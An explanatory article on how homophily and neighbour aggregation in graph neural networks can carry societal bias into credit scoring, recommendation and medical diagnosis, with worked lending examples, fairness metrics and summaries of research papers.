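# How network structure can transmit societal bias in credit scoring, recommendation and medical diagnosis

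## What are graph-based decision systems, and what does it mean for one to be biased?

A graph-based decision system is software that scores, ranks or classifies people partly from their connections: whom they know, whom they pay, what they buy, or whose medical records resemble theirs. Lenders can use such systems to estimate credit risk, online platforms use them to recommend products and acquaintances, and medical researchers use them to predict disease. Connections are useful because they often contain information missing from a person's own file, but they also reflect segregation, exclusion and unequal wealth. Decisions that depend on them can therefore differ by race, sex or age even when the system has no record of those characteristics. Researchers call these characteristics sensitive attributes, and they usually call a system biased when its decisions or errors fall unevenly across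 the groups that a sensitive attribute defines.

In a hypothetical case, a 24-year-old woman with a steady job applies for a small loan. She has never had a credit card, so there is almost no data for a conventional credit score. Lenders call someone like her a thin-file borrower. The lender therefore also looks at three people in her phone contacts who have borrowed from it before. Two of them missed several payments and the third missed one. Her score drops and the lender refuses her. Her own conduct did not lower the score, and whether the refusal was reasonable depends a good deal on how those three people came to be her contacts.

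### Nodes, edges and degree

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. A node's degree is the number of edges it has, so the applicant, with three contacts in the lender's files, has degree three. In lending, the nodes are borrowers, and an edge can stand for a payment, a phone contact or a similarity between two accounts. In recommendation, the nodes are users and products, and an edge means that a user bought, rated or clicked on a product. In diagnosis, the nodes are patients, and an edge means that two patients have similar scans, records or demographics. Researchers call this last kind a population graph.

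Some of these edges are relationships that existed before anyone built a model, while others exist only because a researcher computed them. A graph with computed edges is called a constructed graph. One standard test case is the German Credit graph, described in *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2023). Its nodes are 1,000 clients of a German bank, and an edge means that two clients' credit accounts are similar, even if the clients have never met. Constructed graphs can be very dense. The Credit graph, another standard test case, has 30,000 card users and about 1.4 million edges, according to *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024), so each user is connected to roughly 95 others on average. Much of the published research on "credit" graphs uses constructed graphs, so its results do not transfer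 directly to a lender that uses phone contacts.

### Homophily, and why it is not the same as preference

The applicant's contacts are probably like her in several respects, a tendency sociologists call homophily. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001), in *Birds of a Feather*, reviewed most of a century of studies and found homophily in marriage, friendship, work, advice and even appearing together in public. In the United States, race and ethnicity divided networks most strongly, followed in roughly this order by age, religion, education, occupation and sex.

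In a national survey of American adults, only 8% of those who named at least two confidants named anyone of another race, less than a seventh of what random choice would produce. Among men in Detroit, 38% of close friends were within two years of the man's own age and 72% within eight. People's circles of confidants had about half the educational diversity of the population. They were about 70% as mixed by sex as the population, but relatives accounted for much of that mixing, and separation by sex was considerable among people who were not kin. These surveys show that the pattern is strong and widespread, but they are old and mostly American, so they should not be read as estimates for a lender's customers today.

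McPherson and colleagues warn that such numbers reflect who is available to meet as well as whom people like. They separate baseline homophily, which follows from who is available, from inbreeding homophily, which is any similarity beyond chance. If nine in ten people in a town belong to one group, members of that group will have mostly same-group friends even if everyone picks friends at random. Inbreeding homophily includes the effect of segregated clubs, workplaces and neighbourhoods within the larger population, as well as personal choice. For teenagers, *Strong and weak tie homophily in adolescent friendship networks* gives three separate sources of homophily: a preference for similar peers, exclusion of minority pupils by the majority, and the sorting of pupils by neighbourhood, grade and academic track.

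*Social capital II* (Chetty, Jackson and colleagues, 2022) measured part of this for social class, using data on 70.3 million American Facebook users aged 25 to 44. Among users below the median in socioeconomic status, about 39% of friends ranked above the median, compared with the 50% expected from an even mix. The study then compared these users' friendships with the pool of people in their schools, workplaces, congregations and neighbourhoods. About half of the difference between richer and poorer people's share of high-status friends came from exposure, meaning that poorer people had fewer high-status people around them. The other half came from what the paper calls friending bias, a lower rate of cross-class friendship than the pool would predict.

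Chetty and colleagues use "friending bias" only in a statistical sense, though the name unfortunately sounds like an accusation. A school that puts richer and poorer pupils in different classrooms will show friending bias whatever the pupils want. The rate also varies with the setting. Poorer people befriended richer people in their own postal area 17% less often than the area's make-up would predict, but slightly more often than predicted in religious groups. If personal taste were the whole explanation, the same people should behave alike in both settings. *Social Capital in the United Kingdom* (Harris, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), a similar study of 20.5 million British users, attributes 59% of the gap to friending bias, 32% to exposure and 9% to differences in where people make friends. The split between exposure and friending bias depends on which settings are measured, and the British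 study used a different list, so it would be rash to conclude that the British are choosier than Americans.

For the applicant, this means that her three contacts partly record where she went to school and where she could afford to live.

### Measuring homophily in a graph

Computer scientists use a simpler measure, the share of edges that join two nodes of the same kind. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, define two versions of it. Write $\mathcal{E}$ for the set of edges, $|\mathcal{E}|$ for their number, $s_i$ for the sensitive attribute of node $i$ and $y_i$ for its label, which is the outcome the system tries to predict. The symbol $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

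$$\text{sensitive homophily} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{E}} \mathbb{1}(s_i = s_j), \qquad \text{label homophily} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{E}} \mathbb{1}(y_i = y_j).$$

If two of the applicant's three contacts share her ethnicity, two of her three edges count towards sensitive homophily. Label homophily makes the graph useful to the lender. If people who repay tend to know others who repay, an applicant's contacts help predict whether she will repay. The two kinds of homophily can differ widely in the same graph, as Zhu and colleagues show with figures for three constructed graphs.

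| Graph | Meaning of an edge | Sensitive attribute | Sensitive homophily | Label homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Similar credit accounts | Gender | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Credit | Similar purchases and payments | Age | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Bail | Similar criminal records and demographics | Race | 0.52 | 0.81 |

In the German graph, then, an edge indicates a shared gender more reliably than a shared credit rating. *Towards Fair Graph Representation Learning in Social Networks* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly the same values for sensitive homophily. Among graphs of observed relationships, Jiang and colleagues report sensitive homophily of about 95% for two samples of Pokec, a Slovak social network, and 72% for a graph of professional basketball players. The Pokec figure is unsurprising because the sensitive attribute is the user's region, and people often befriend others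 who live nearby.

These shares need to be compared with chance, but the papers often omit this comparison. If a fraction $p$ of the nodes belongs to one group and the rest to another, edges drawn at random join same-group nodes with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. This is 0.5 for two equal groups but 0.82 for a 90–10 split, so a sensitive homophily of 0.82 could reflect strong separation or none, depending on the group sizes. Zhang and colleagues count a graph as highly homophilous from 0.5 upwards, which is too generous because the expected share for random edges between two groups is always at least 0.5. Zhu and colleagues describe all three of their graphs as having high sensitive homophily, which is hard to reconcile with the value of 0.52 for Bail.

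A single figure for the whole graph also hides variation between people. *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* (2024) computes the same share for each node separately, using only that node's edges, to give its local homophily. Someone who married into another community can have a local homophily near zero even if the figure for the whole graph is 0.9.

### How a graph neural network reaches a prediction

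A lender could use the applicant's contacts crudely, for example by subtracting points for each one who defaulted. Most of the research concerns a more flexible method, the graph neural network (GNN). A GNN starts with each node's features, such as income and length of employment, and blends them with those of the node's neighbours. This step is called neighbourhood aggregation or message passing. The network then multiplies the blend by weights, which are numbers learned from past cases, and passes the result through a simple function to produce a list of numbers called the node's representation. It usually repeats these steps once or twice more, then uses the final representation to make a prediction, in this case the probability that the applicant will repay.

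The standard version is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. For a single node $i$, one round, or layer, fits on a line:

$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N_i} \frac{h_j W}{\sqrt{m_i m_j}}\Big)$$

- $h_j$ is the row of numbers that describes node $j$ before the round, and $h_i'$ is the row that describes node $i$ after it. In the first round, $h_j$ holds the node's raw features.
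- $N_i$ is the set of node $i$'s neighbours together with node $i$ itself, so that its own features stay in the blend. The sign $\sum$ adds up the contributions of all the nodes in that set.
- $m_i$ is the number of nodes in $N_i$, which is node $i$'s degree plus one, and $m_j$ is the same number for node $j$.
- $W$ is the table of learned weights. Each layer has its own.
- $\sigma$ is the simple function mentioned above. A common choice, called ReLU, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero.

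The square root scales the blend so that node $j$ contributes to node $i$ with weight $1/\sqrt{m_i m_j}$. The applicant has three contacts and also counts herself, so her $m$ is 4. If each contact also has an $m$ of 4, every weight is one quarter and the blend is an ordinary average. Suppose one feature measures steadiness of income from 0 to 1, and she has 0.8 while her contacts have 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. After one round of aggregation, before the learned weights are applied, her value is 0.4. A contact who knew many more people, with an $m$ of 16, would count for less, with a weight of one eighth.

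With two layers, her contacts' contacts also affect her score, because their features have already entered her contacts' representations. In a graph with high sensitive homophily, repeated aggregation tends to make members of the same group resemble each other, so it can widen a gap between groups. Removing the sum over neighbours leaves an ordinary neural network, called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which scores each applicant from their own features alone. The MLP is the natural baseline for measuring what the graph adds.

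Training adjusts the weights until predictions match known outcomes as well as possible. Only some nodes need a known outcome. In their tests on networks of scientific papers, Kipf and Welling used 20 labelled papers per subject class and the features of all the rest. A lender is in a similar position, because it knows whether past borrowers repaid but not whether the people it refused would have.

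### Where societal bias enters

A GCN makes predictions from features and edges, and it is trained on recorded outcomes. Societal bias can enter through any of the three, and deleting the column for race or sex does not fix the bias in any of them.

The most familiar way for bias to enter a graph-based system is through its node features. Length of credit history looks neutral, but if banks long avoided lending in certain districts, people from those districts will have shorter histories for reasons unrelated to their reliability. Credit models that don't use a graph have the same problem.

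Recorded outcomes are harder to inspect because they serve as the model's ground truth. In the Bail graph, the nodes are defendants and the task is to predict crime after release. Rearrest records include only what the police noticed, so heavier policing of one neighbourhood will raise its recorded rate even if behaviour there is no different. In lending, a borrower who was charged a higher interest rate because of where she lived may default because of that rate, and the record will show only the default. Hospital records can list a patient as healthy because nobody ordered the test.

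Graph-based systems can also take in bias through their edges, which other systems don't have. The American friendship data give an example. If a school separates richer from poorer pupils, and a lender later uses their friendships to assess their credit, the school's separation of pupils becomes an input to the loan decision. This can happen even when the features are accurate and the outcomes are honestly recorded.

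Features and edges can also share a cause. Zhang and colleagues draw a causal diagram in which the sensitive attribute influences both a person's features and their connections, so a network trained on both can easily learn a link between group and outcome. A theorem in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage* (2022) is consistent with this account. It puts an upper limit on the difference between two groups' representations, and that limit depends on how much the groups' features differed at the start and on the homophily of the network. The actual difference may be far smaller than the limit. The paper does not list recorded outcomes among the quantities that determine the limit.

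### Two measures of a gap

To say how biased a system is, researchers mostly use two numbers, which Qian and colleagues define as follows. Let $\hat{y}=1$ mean a favourable prediction, $y=1$ a favourable true outcome, and $s$ the group, either A or B. For a group $g$, write $r_g = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=g)$ for the share of its members who get a favourable prediction. Write $t_g = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=g,\, y=1)$ for the same share among those members whose true outcome is favourable. Then

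$$\text{demographic parity gap} = |r_A - r_B|$$

$$\text{equal opportunity gap} = |t_A - t_B|$$

The demographic parity gap compares approval rates among all applicants, while the equal opportunity gap compares them only among applicants who would repay. The table uses a hypothetical example of 20 applicants, ten in group A and ten in group B, and assumes we know who would repay. It shows the number of people approved under four possible lending rules.

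| | Applicants | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Group A, would not repay | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group B, would repay | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Group B, would not repay | 6 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **Demographic parity gap** | | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| **Equal opportunity gap** | | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Under Rule 1, the lender approves seven of ten people in group A and three of ten in group B, so the demographic parity gap is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. Among reliable borrowers, meaning those who would repay, it approves six of eight in group A (0.75) and two of four in group B (0.50), so the equal opportunity gap is 0.25. Under Rule 2, the lender approves a third reliable borrower in group B in place of the unreliable one. This closes the equal opportunity gap but leaves the demographic parity gap at 0.40. Under Rule 3, the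 lender approves 70% of each group, which closes the demographic parity gap, but it now approves every reliable borrower in group B and only three quarters of those in group A.

The measures can disagree because 80% of applicants in group A would repay, compared with 40% in group B. If the lender approves three quarters of the reliable applicants in each group and no one else, it approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B. While it approves reliable applicants at that same rate, it can close the gap only by lending to people who will not repay. Rule 4 does this by approving four of the six unreliable applicants in group B and one of the two in group A. Both gaps are then zero, but four of the seven borrowers in group B default, which is hard to call a good result for that group.

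Neither a gap of zero nor a large gap is enough to show whether a set of decisions is just. Much depends on why only 40% of group B would repay. If the cause is a higher interest rate that the same lender charged them, Rule 2 passes the equal opportunity test only because the definition of a reliable borrower already reflects that earlier wrong. Demographic parity avoids this problem by ignoring repayment altogether, but that also means a careful lender and a reckless one can satisfy it equally well. Large gaps can also arise by chance when groups are small, in real data as in this example, where group B has only four reliable applicants and a single decision changes their approval rate by 25 percentage points.

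Both measures describe groups. The woman with the steady job might apply to a lender whose gaps are both zero and still be refused a loan because of three contacts in her phone. She would object that the lender judged her by what other people did, which neither gap measures.

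## How does averaging over neighbours carry group membership into a prediction?

Averaging over neighbours pulls the means of different groups closer together, because most people have some contacts in the other group. It also removes much of the variation among individuals, because one contact's high value offsets another's low one. If the second effect outweighs the first, the groups become easier to tell apart, and a lender's cutoff divides them more sharply.

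### A worked example

Suppose a lender scores people on one feature, steadiness of income, measured so that zero is the overall average. Groups A and B are equal in size, with means of +0.5 and −0.5. Within each group, values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. If the lender approves everyone above zero, it approves 69% of group A and 31% of group B, a demographic parity gap of about 38 percentage points.

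Now the lender replaces each person's value with the average over ten contacts, eight of them from the person's own group. The expected average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.3 for someone in group A and −0.3 for someone in group B, so the gap in means falls from 1.0 to 0.6. If we assume for now that contacts' values are independent once we know their groups, the standard deviation falls further, from 1 to 1/√10, or 0.316. The standardised gap, which is the gap in means divided by the standard deviation, therefore rises from 1.0 to 1.9.

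| Score based on | Gap in means | Spread | Standardised gap | Approved in A | Approved in B | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own value | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 31% | 38 |
| Ten contacts, 8 from own group | 0.6 | 0.316 | 1.9 | 83% | 17% | 66 |
| Ten contacts, 6 from own group | 0.2 | 0.316 | 0.63 | 62% | 38% | 25 |

The lender approves half of all applicants in every row, so its overall strictness does not change. Averaging nearly doubles the difference in approval rates when eight in ten of an applicant's contacts belong to the same group as the applicant, and reduces it by about a third when six in ten do.

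The equal opportunity gap can change even more. Suppose the people who would repay are exactly those whose own value is above zero. A lender that uses people's own values then approves everyone who would repay in both groups, so the gap is zero. If the lender instead uses the average value of ten contacts, eight from the person's own group and two from the other, the person's own value no longer affects the decision. The lender then approves 83% of those who would repay in group A and 17% in group B, so the gap rises to 66 points.

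A GCN is less extreme because it includes the person's own value in the average, here with a weight of one eleventh. This protects the individual a little, but it also adds one more value from the person's own group. The difference in approval rates is 71 points with eight same-group contacts and 35 with six.

### When does averaging widen the gap?

Write $h$ for the share of a person's contacts who belong to the same group, $d$ for the number of contacts, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ for the group means and $\sigma$ for the spread within each group. After one round of averaging over contacts only, the gap in means is

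$$\big[h\mu_A + (1-h)\mu_B\big] - \big[h\mu_B + (1-h)\mu_A\big] = (2h-1)(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

and the spread is $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$. The new standardised gap is therefore

$$\frac{(2h-1)(\mu_A-\mu_B)}{\sigma/\sqrt{d}} = (2h-1)\sqrt{d}\;\times\;\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sigma}.$$

The last fraction is the standardised gap before averaging, so averaging widens it when

$$(2h-1)\sqrt{d} > 1.$$

The homophily needed to meet this condition falls quickly as people have more contacts.

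| Contacts per person | Averaging widens the gap if sensitive homophily exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | never |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.66 |
| 25 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.55 |

In a well-connected population, mild separation is therefore enough for averages over neighbours to distinguish the groups. The averages also distinguish them when most contacts come from the other group. If only two of ten contacts come from a person's own group, the means become −0.3 for group A and +0.3 for group B. This reverses the order of the means, but the groups are as easy to tell apart as when eight of ten contacts come from a person's own group.

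The condition assumes groups of equal size. More generally, if members of A have a fraction $h_A$ of their contacts in A and members of B have a fraction $h_B$ in B, the factor $2h-1$ becomes $h_A + h_B - 1$. This matters for interpreting published homophily figures. For example, a population split 90–10 with random edges has a sensitive homophily of 0.82, but $h_A$ is 0.9 and $h_B$ is 0.1, so the factor is zero and averaging removes the gap in means.

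The assumption of independence is more doubtful. People's contacts resemble each other in ways that group membership doesn't explain. They may share an employer, for example, and lose their jobs together. If any two of a person's contacts have a correlation of $\rho$ after accounting for group membership, the spread after averaging is $\sigma\sqrt{(1+(d-1)\rho)/d}$, which shrinks more slowly. In the example with eight same-group contacts, a correlation of 0.3 brings the standardised gap back to 0.99 and the difference in approval rates back to 38 points, the same as with no averaging. Beyond a certain point, extra contacts also stop helping to separate the groups. However many there are, averaging widens the gap only if $2h-1$ exceeds $\sqrt{\rho}$. The simple condition therefore overstates the danger in graphs where neighbours are alike for many reasons at once, such as constructed graphs,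 which join people because their features are similar.

*BeMap* (Lin, Kang and colleagues, 2023), which proposes balancing the groups in each node's neighbourhood, gives average degrees for several standard graphs. These give a rough idea of where real data fall. The paper's version of Pokec-z, one of the two Pokec samples, has an average degree of 6.4. With sensitive homophily of about 95%, $(2h-1)\sqrt{d}$ is about 2.3, well above 1. The Bail graph has an average degree of 35.2, but its sensitive homophily is only 0.52, so the result is about 0.24. The homophily and degree figures come from different samples of the same data, so these are estimates at best, but they suggest that one round of averaging should widen regional differences in Pokec-z and narrow racial differences in Bail.

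### A more general theorem

Jiang and colleagues prove a version of this condition for random graphs with two groups of any size. They describe a graph by its number of nodes, edge density (the probability that two nodes share an edge), sensitive homophily and the fraction $c$ of nodes in one group. Edges form independently. Each node's features are drawn from a bell curve that depends only on its group, and the two groups' curves have different means but the same spread.

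To measure bias, they ask how much a node's features reveal about its group. The exact quantity, called mutual information, is hard to compute, so they use an upper limit on it. When the two groups have the same spread, the limit simplifies to

$$-(1-c)\ln\!\big[(1-c) + c\,e^{-D}\big] - c\,\ln\!\big[c + (1-c)\,e^{-D}\big]$$

where $D$ is half the square of the standardised gap. For the worked example with eight same-group contacts, the limit rises from 0.32 to 0.78 of a bit, and one full bit would identify the group with certainty.

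The theorem holds that aggregation increases this quantity whenever

$$(\nu_1-\nu_2)^2 \min(\zeta_1,\zeta_2) > 1.$$

Here $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ are the expected neighbourhood sizes in the two groups, counting the node itself. The share of group 1's neighbourhoods that belongs to group 1 is $\nu_1$, and the share of group 2's neighbourhoods that belongs to group 1 is $\nu_2$. The difference $\nu_1-\nu_2$ is the factor $h_A+h_B-1$ from above, adjusted to count the node itself. Taking the square root of both sides gives the condition from the worked example, with the smaller neighbourhood size in place of $d$.

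Jiang and colleagues conclude that as sensitive homophily approaches 1, $\nu_1-\nu_2$ approaches 1 and the condition always holds, and that the condition is easier to meet in larger or denser graphs. The effects of size and density both come from degree, because at a fixed density, doubling the number of nodes roughly doubles the number of neighbours each node has. Real social networks seldom grow that way. People don't gain twice as many friends when a platform doubles its membership, and if degree stays the same, the size of the graph makes almost no difference. Jiang and colleagues also find that, for a given sensitive homophily, bias grows more when the groups are balanced, because that level of homophily is then further from what chance would produce.

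The result shows that aggregation does not always increase bias, contrary to a common belief. Jiang and colleagues write that only sufficiently high sensitive homophily increases bias, but their theorem is weaker than that. It gives a sufficient condition, so it does not rule out an increase when the condition fails. It also concerns an upper limit on the information about group membership, and that limit can rise while the true amount does not. Later statements of the claim are often even less careful. *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2023) presents the same method for reducing bias, and its abstract says that neighbour aggregation "amplifies biases", without mentioning a threshold.

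Homophily may also be too narrow a description of how a graph's structure affects predictions. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (2026), which studies the prediction of new edges, notes that research on structural bias still focuses on homophily, even though conventional measures of homophily do not fully explain how GNNs behave.

### From representations to approval rates

The network's last step turns a representation into a prediction, and it can enlarge or reduce differences between groups. A representation that reveals group membership therefore does not necessarily lead to unequal decisions. In *FairProp*, Kariotakis and Konar (2026) work out how large the resulting demographic parity gap can be for any number of groups.

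For a yes-or-no prediction, let $\delta$ be the largest distance between two groups' mean representations, $C_k$ the covariance matrix of group $k$ (a table describing how its members vary around their mean), and $W$ the weights of the final step. The gap between groups in average predicted probability is at most

$$\frac{L}{\sqrt{2}}\left(\lVert W\rVert\,\delta + 2\max_k \sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(W C_k W^\top)}\right)$$

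where $\lVert W\rVert$ is the largest factor by which the weights can stretch a difference, and $L$ is the steepest slope of the function that turns scores into probabilities, ½ in the usual case. The expression $\operatorname{tr}(\cdot)$ adds up the variances of a group's scores. So the limit has one part that depends on the distance between group means and another that depends on the spread within groups.

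More spread raises the limit, even though less spread widened the gap in the worked example. Spread appears in the formula because probabilities follow a curve. If two groups have the same mean score, just below the cutoff, the more varied group will have more members above it, so equal means don't guarantee equal approval rates. When the output is a straight-line function of the representation, as in predicting an income, this problem disappears, and Kariotakis and Konar's limit reduces to $\lVert W\rVert\,\delta$.

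In the worked example, averaging shrinks the spread of the scores, leaving them all close to zero. Training can then produce larger weights, which spread the scores out again so that the network can distinguish applicants. The table applies the limit to the example with eight same-group contacts in ten, using a standard S-shaped curve to turn scores into probabilities.

| | Gap in mean scores | Spread of scores | Highest possible gap in average probability | Actual gap |
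|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before averaging | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| After averaging, same weights | 0.6 | 0.316 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| After averaging, weights 3.16 times larger | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.38 |

If the weights stay the same, averaging reduces the gap in average probability. The gap grows only when the network enlarges the scores, or when the lender applies a cutoff, whose result doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The table also shows that the limit is loose, at two to four times the actual gap. Kariotakis and Konar prove that it is at least as tight as the closest earlier result whenever there are at least as many nodes as classes to predict. The earlier result includes a term that grows with the square root of the number of nodes, which makes it nearly useless for a large graph. Even so, the new limit is more useful for identifying what to control than for predicting how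 unequal a given lender's decisions will be.

The same two quantities appear when a system predicts edges, such as which users will become friends. Here the gap is the difference between the average predicted probability for same-group pairs and that for different-group pairs. Kariotakis and Konar give an upper bound on this gap based on the distance between group means, the spread within groups and the maximum length of a representation.

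### Why deleting the attribute does not remove it

Lenders often respond to concerns about discrimination by removing race or sex from their data. In the worked example, the lender could still infer group membership even though it was never a feature. Guessing "group A" whenever a person's income value is above zero is right 69% of the time. Applying the same rule to the average income value of the person's ten contacts raises this to 83%. Each contact's value is weak evidence of that contact's group, which is in turn evidence of the person's group, and averaging combines the evidence from all ten contacts.

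Lin and colleagues tested this on Pokec-z, where the sensitive attribute is the user's region. Their version of the graph has 5,631 users, 17,855 edges and 59 features. They trained a two-layer GCN and a two-layer MLP to predict users' field of work, without giving either network the region. The networks had the same layer sizes and activation function, and differed only in whether they aggregated over neighbours. Once each network had reached its best performance, Lin and colleagues froze its first layer and used that layer's output to represent each user. They then trained a logistic regression classifier on each set of representations to predict region.

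With the MLP's representations, the classifier assigned every user to the majority region, even those in the minority region whose contacts all lived there too. With the GCN's representations, it was much more accurate for users whose contacts lived mostly in the minority region. Lin and colleagues plot accuracy in ten bands, by the share of a user's contacts in the majority region, but do not give the numbers, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

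They conclude that the MLP's representations have little correlation with region, which goes somewhat too far. When one group is larger, a classifier can do best by always guessing that group, even if the features contain modest information about the other. The high sensitive homophily of Pokec-z also makes leakage easier. And the test shows that region was present in the GCN's first layer, but not that the network's predictions depended on it. In a separate comparison of methods, Lin and colleagues found that a GCN predicted field of work on Pokec-z with 71% accuracy and a demographic parity gap of 8.9 points, but they do not list the gap for an MLP.

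A later experiment in *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (Loveland, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) bears on how much information the features need to contain. It used artificial graphs in which the researchers could set how strongly the features encoded the sensitive attribute, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (explicitly). When they reduced this strength to 0.25 in graphs with high sensitive homophily, most of the fairness gaps for GCN-type networks stayed the same or fell by only a couple of percent. This is unsurprising given the condition derived above. The graphs have 1,000 nodes and 10,000 edges, so the average degree is 20. At a sensitive homophily of 0.9, one round of averaging multiplies a standardised gap by about 3.6, which would turn a gap of 0.25 into 0.9.

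If no feature differs between groups, a plain average over neighbours won't create a difference. A GCN's weighting can create one from the edges alone, because the weights depend on degree and do not always add up to 1. Take a feature that equals 1 for everybody. For an applicant with three contacts, each of whom also has three, the GCN's weighted sum is 1. If those contacts each have 15 contacts instead, the applicant's own value has weight ¼ and each contact's has weight ⅛, so the sum is ¼ + 3 × ⅛ = 0.625. A GCN can therefore compute different values for a group whose members know better-connected people, even when all of the group's recorded features are identical to everyone else's.

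### What further layers do

A second round of averaging repeats the process with the contacts' contacts. In the worked example, the gap in means falls again, from 0.6 to 0.36. If the applicant's contacts have no other contacts in common, the spread falls from 0.316 to 0.138, so the standardised gap rises from 1.9 to 2.6 and the difference in approval rates rises from 66 points to 81. The spread shrinks less in the second round because some paths lead back to the applicant. It would shrink even less in real networks, where friends often share friends.

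Lin and colleagues state a theorem on this shrinkage for a simplified GCN with no activation function. They take the part of each representation that causes bias and measure its average squared distance from the group's centre. Each layer multiplies that distance by the average of 1/degree. If every node has ten contacts, the distance falls to a tenth, as in the worked example, where the variance fell from 1 to 0.1. Their further claim that each group's centre stays where it was is harder to accept, because their proof assumes that every possible edge is equally likely, regardless of group. Both groups would then have the same mix of contacts, so averaging would bring their centres together. The appendix shows only that the average over all nodes stays fixed. The theorem describes the loss of individual variation well enough, but it leaves out the convergence of the groups, which the calculation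 must also include.

With many layers, the representations of all nodes converge, a problem known as oversmoothing. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, analyse this by treating layers as steps in a diffusion process, like heat spreading through a material. Any set of values on a graph is a combination of patterns that fade at different rates, and those in which neighbours mostly agree fade slowly. In a graph with high sensitive homophily, group membership is such a pattern. In the worked example, it retains 60% of its strength after one round and 36% after two, while purely individual variation retains 32% and 14%. After a few layers, the remaining variation therefore increasingly reflects which part of the network someone belongs to.

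The difference between groups never fades if no edges connect them. In a connected graph, repeated plain averaging eventually removes it, along with everything that could help predict repayment. Under a GCN's weighting, the representations in the limit still depend on degree, so groups that differ in degree would still differ. Most GNNs stop long before this limit, after only a few layers, when group differences can still be growing relative to individual ones. *FairWire* (2024) gives an upper bound on the difference between one group's representations and everyone else's. The bound applies after any layer and to more than two groups, provided that the groups are not extremely unequal in size. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues note that graph structure can reduce bias as well as amplify it, and describe reconciling the two effects as an open problem.

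### Networks that keep a person's own features separate

Much of the trouble in the worked example came from blending a person's own value with their contacts' values into a single number. GNNs designed for heterophilous graphs, in which connected nodes often differ, typically avoid this by keeping a node's own features separate from the neighbours' average or adding them back in later. The network can then learn how much weight to give each.

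Loveland and colleagues compared three networks that assume homophily, including the GCN, with four that do not. They used artificial graphs in which label homophily and sensitive homophily each varied from 0.1 to 0.9. They generated ten graphs per setting and trained each network three times on each graph. The networks that do not assume homophily predicted more accurately and had smaller fairness gaps in nearly every type of neighbourhood. Their advantage was greatest where at least 80% or at most 20% of a person's neighbours belonged to that person's group, which fits the finding above that averaging exposes group membership in both cases. The advantage was also large where label homophily and sensitive homophily differed.

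The results on real networks are less uniform. The table gives averages for each family of networks.

| Graph | Type of network | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec | Assumes homophily | 66% | 6 points | 4 points |
| Pokec | Does not assume it | 69% | 1 point | 2 points |
| NBA players | Assumes homophily | 63% | 8 points | 6 points |
| NBA players | Does not assume it | 72% | 4 points | 11 points |

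On Pokec, a graph of 66,569 users, the networks that do not assume homophily did better on every measure, though Loveland and colleagues trained each one only three times. On the basketball graph of 403 players, the equal opportunity gap of these networks was nearly twice that of the networks that assume homophily. Loveland and colleagues say this graph is too small for firm conclusions about fairness. They also write that the networks that do not assume homophily improved accuracy there "without degrading fairness", which the larger gap contradicts.

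Keeping a person's own features separate from their neighbours' average does not hide group membership. In the worked example, the standardised gap between groups is 2.14 when both values are available, slightly more than the 2.11 in a GCN's blend. The smaller gaps on Pokec must therefore come from how the networks learned to use the information. A network with two separate inputs can rely on an applicant's own record when that predicts repayment better, whereas a GCN has already mixed it with ten other people's. If group membership helps to predict the recorded outcome, either kind of network can reduce its training error by using it.

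## Why can people with few or unusual connections be judged less accurately?

An average over two contacts is much noisier than an average over fifty. A lender that relies on such averages will misjudge people with few contacts more often, even if it approves them at the same rate as everyone else. It will also misjudge people whose contacts are unlike them, and having more contacts can make these errors more likely. Both problems start with individuals, but they harm a group when its members are more likely than other people to have few contacts or contacts unlike them.

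### Few connections

In a variant of the earlier lending example, the two groups are people who would repay, with a mean of +0.5, and people who would not, with a mean of −0.5. Eight in ten of a person's contacts share that person's outcome, so a contact's expected value is +0.3 for people who would repay and −0.3 for people who would not. If contacts are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the average over $d$ contacts has variance $1/d$, which is 0.5 for two contacts and 0.02 for fifty. The lender still approves everyone above zero.

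| Contacts | Standard deviation of their average | Misjudged, using contacts only | Misjudged, using contacts and own value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 31% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 34% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 17% | 15% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 1.7% | 1.5% |

When the lender uses only two contacts per applicant, it refuses 34% of reliable applicants and approves 34% of unreliable ones. If half of all applicants are reliable, it approves half of all applicants, however many contacts they have, so approval rates will not reveal that it judges people with few contacts less accurately.

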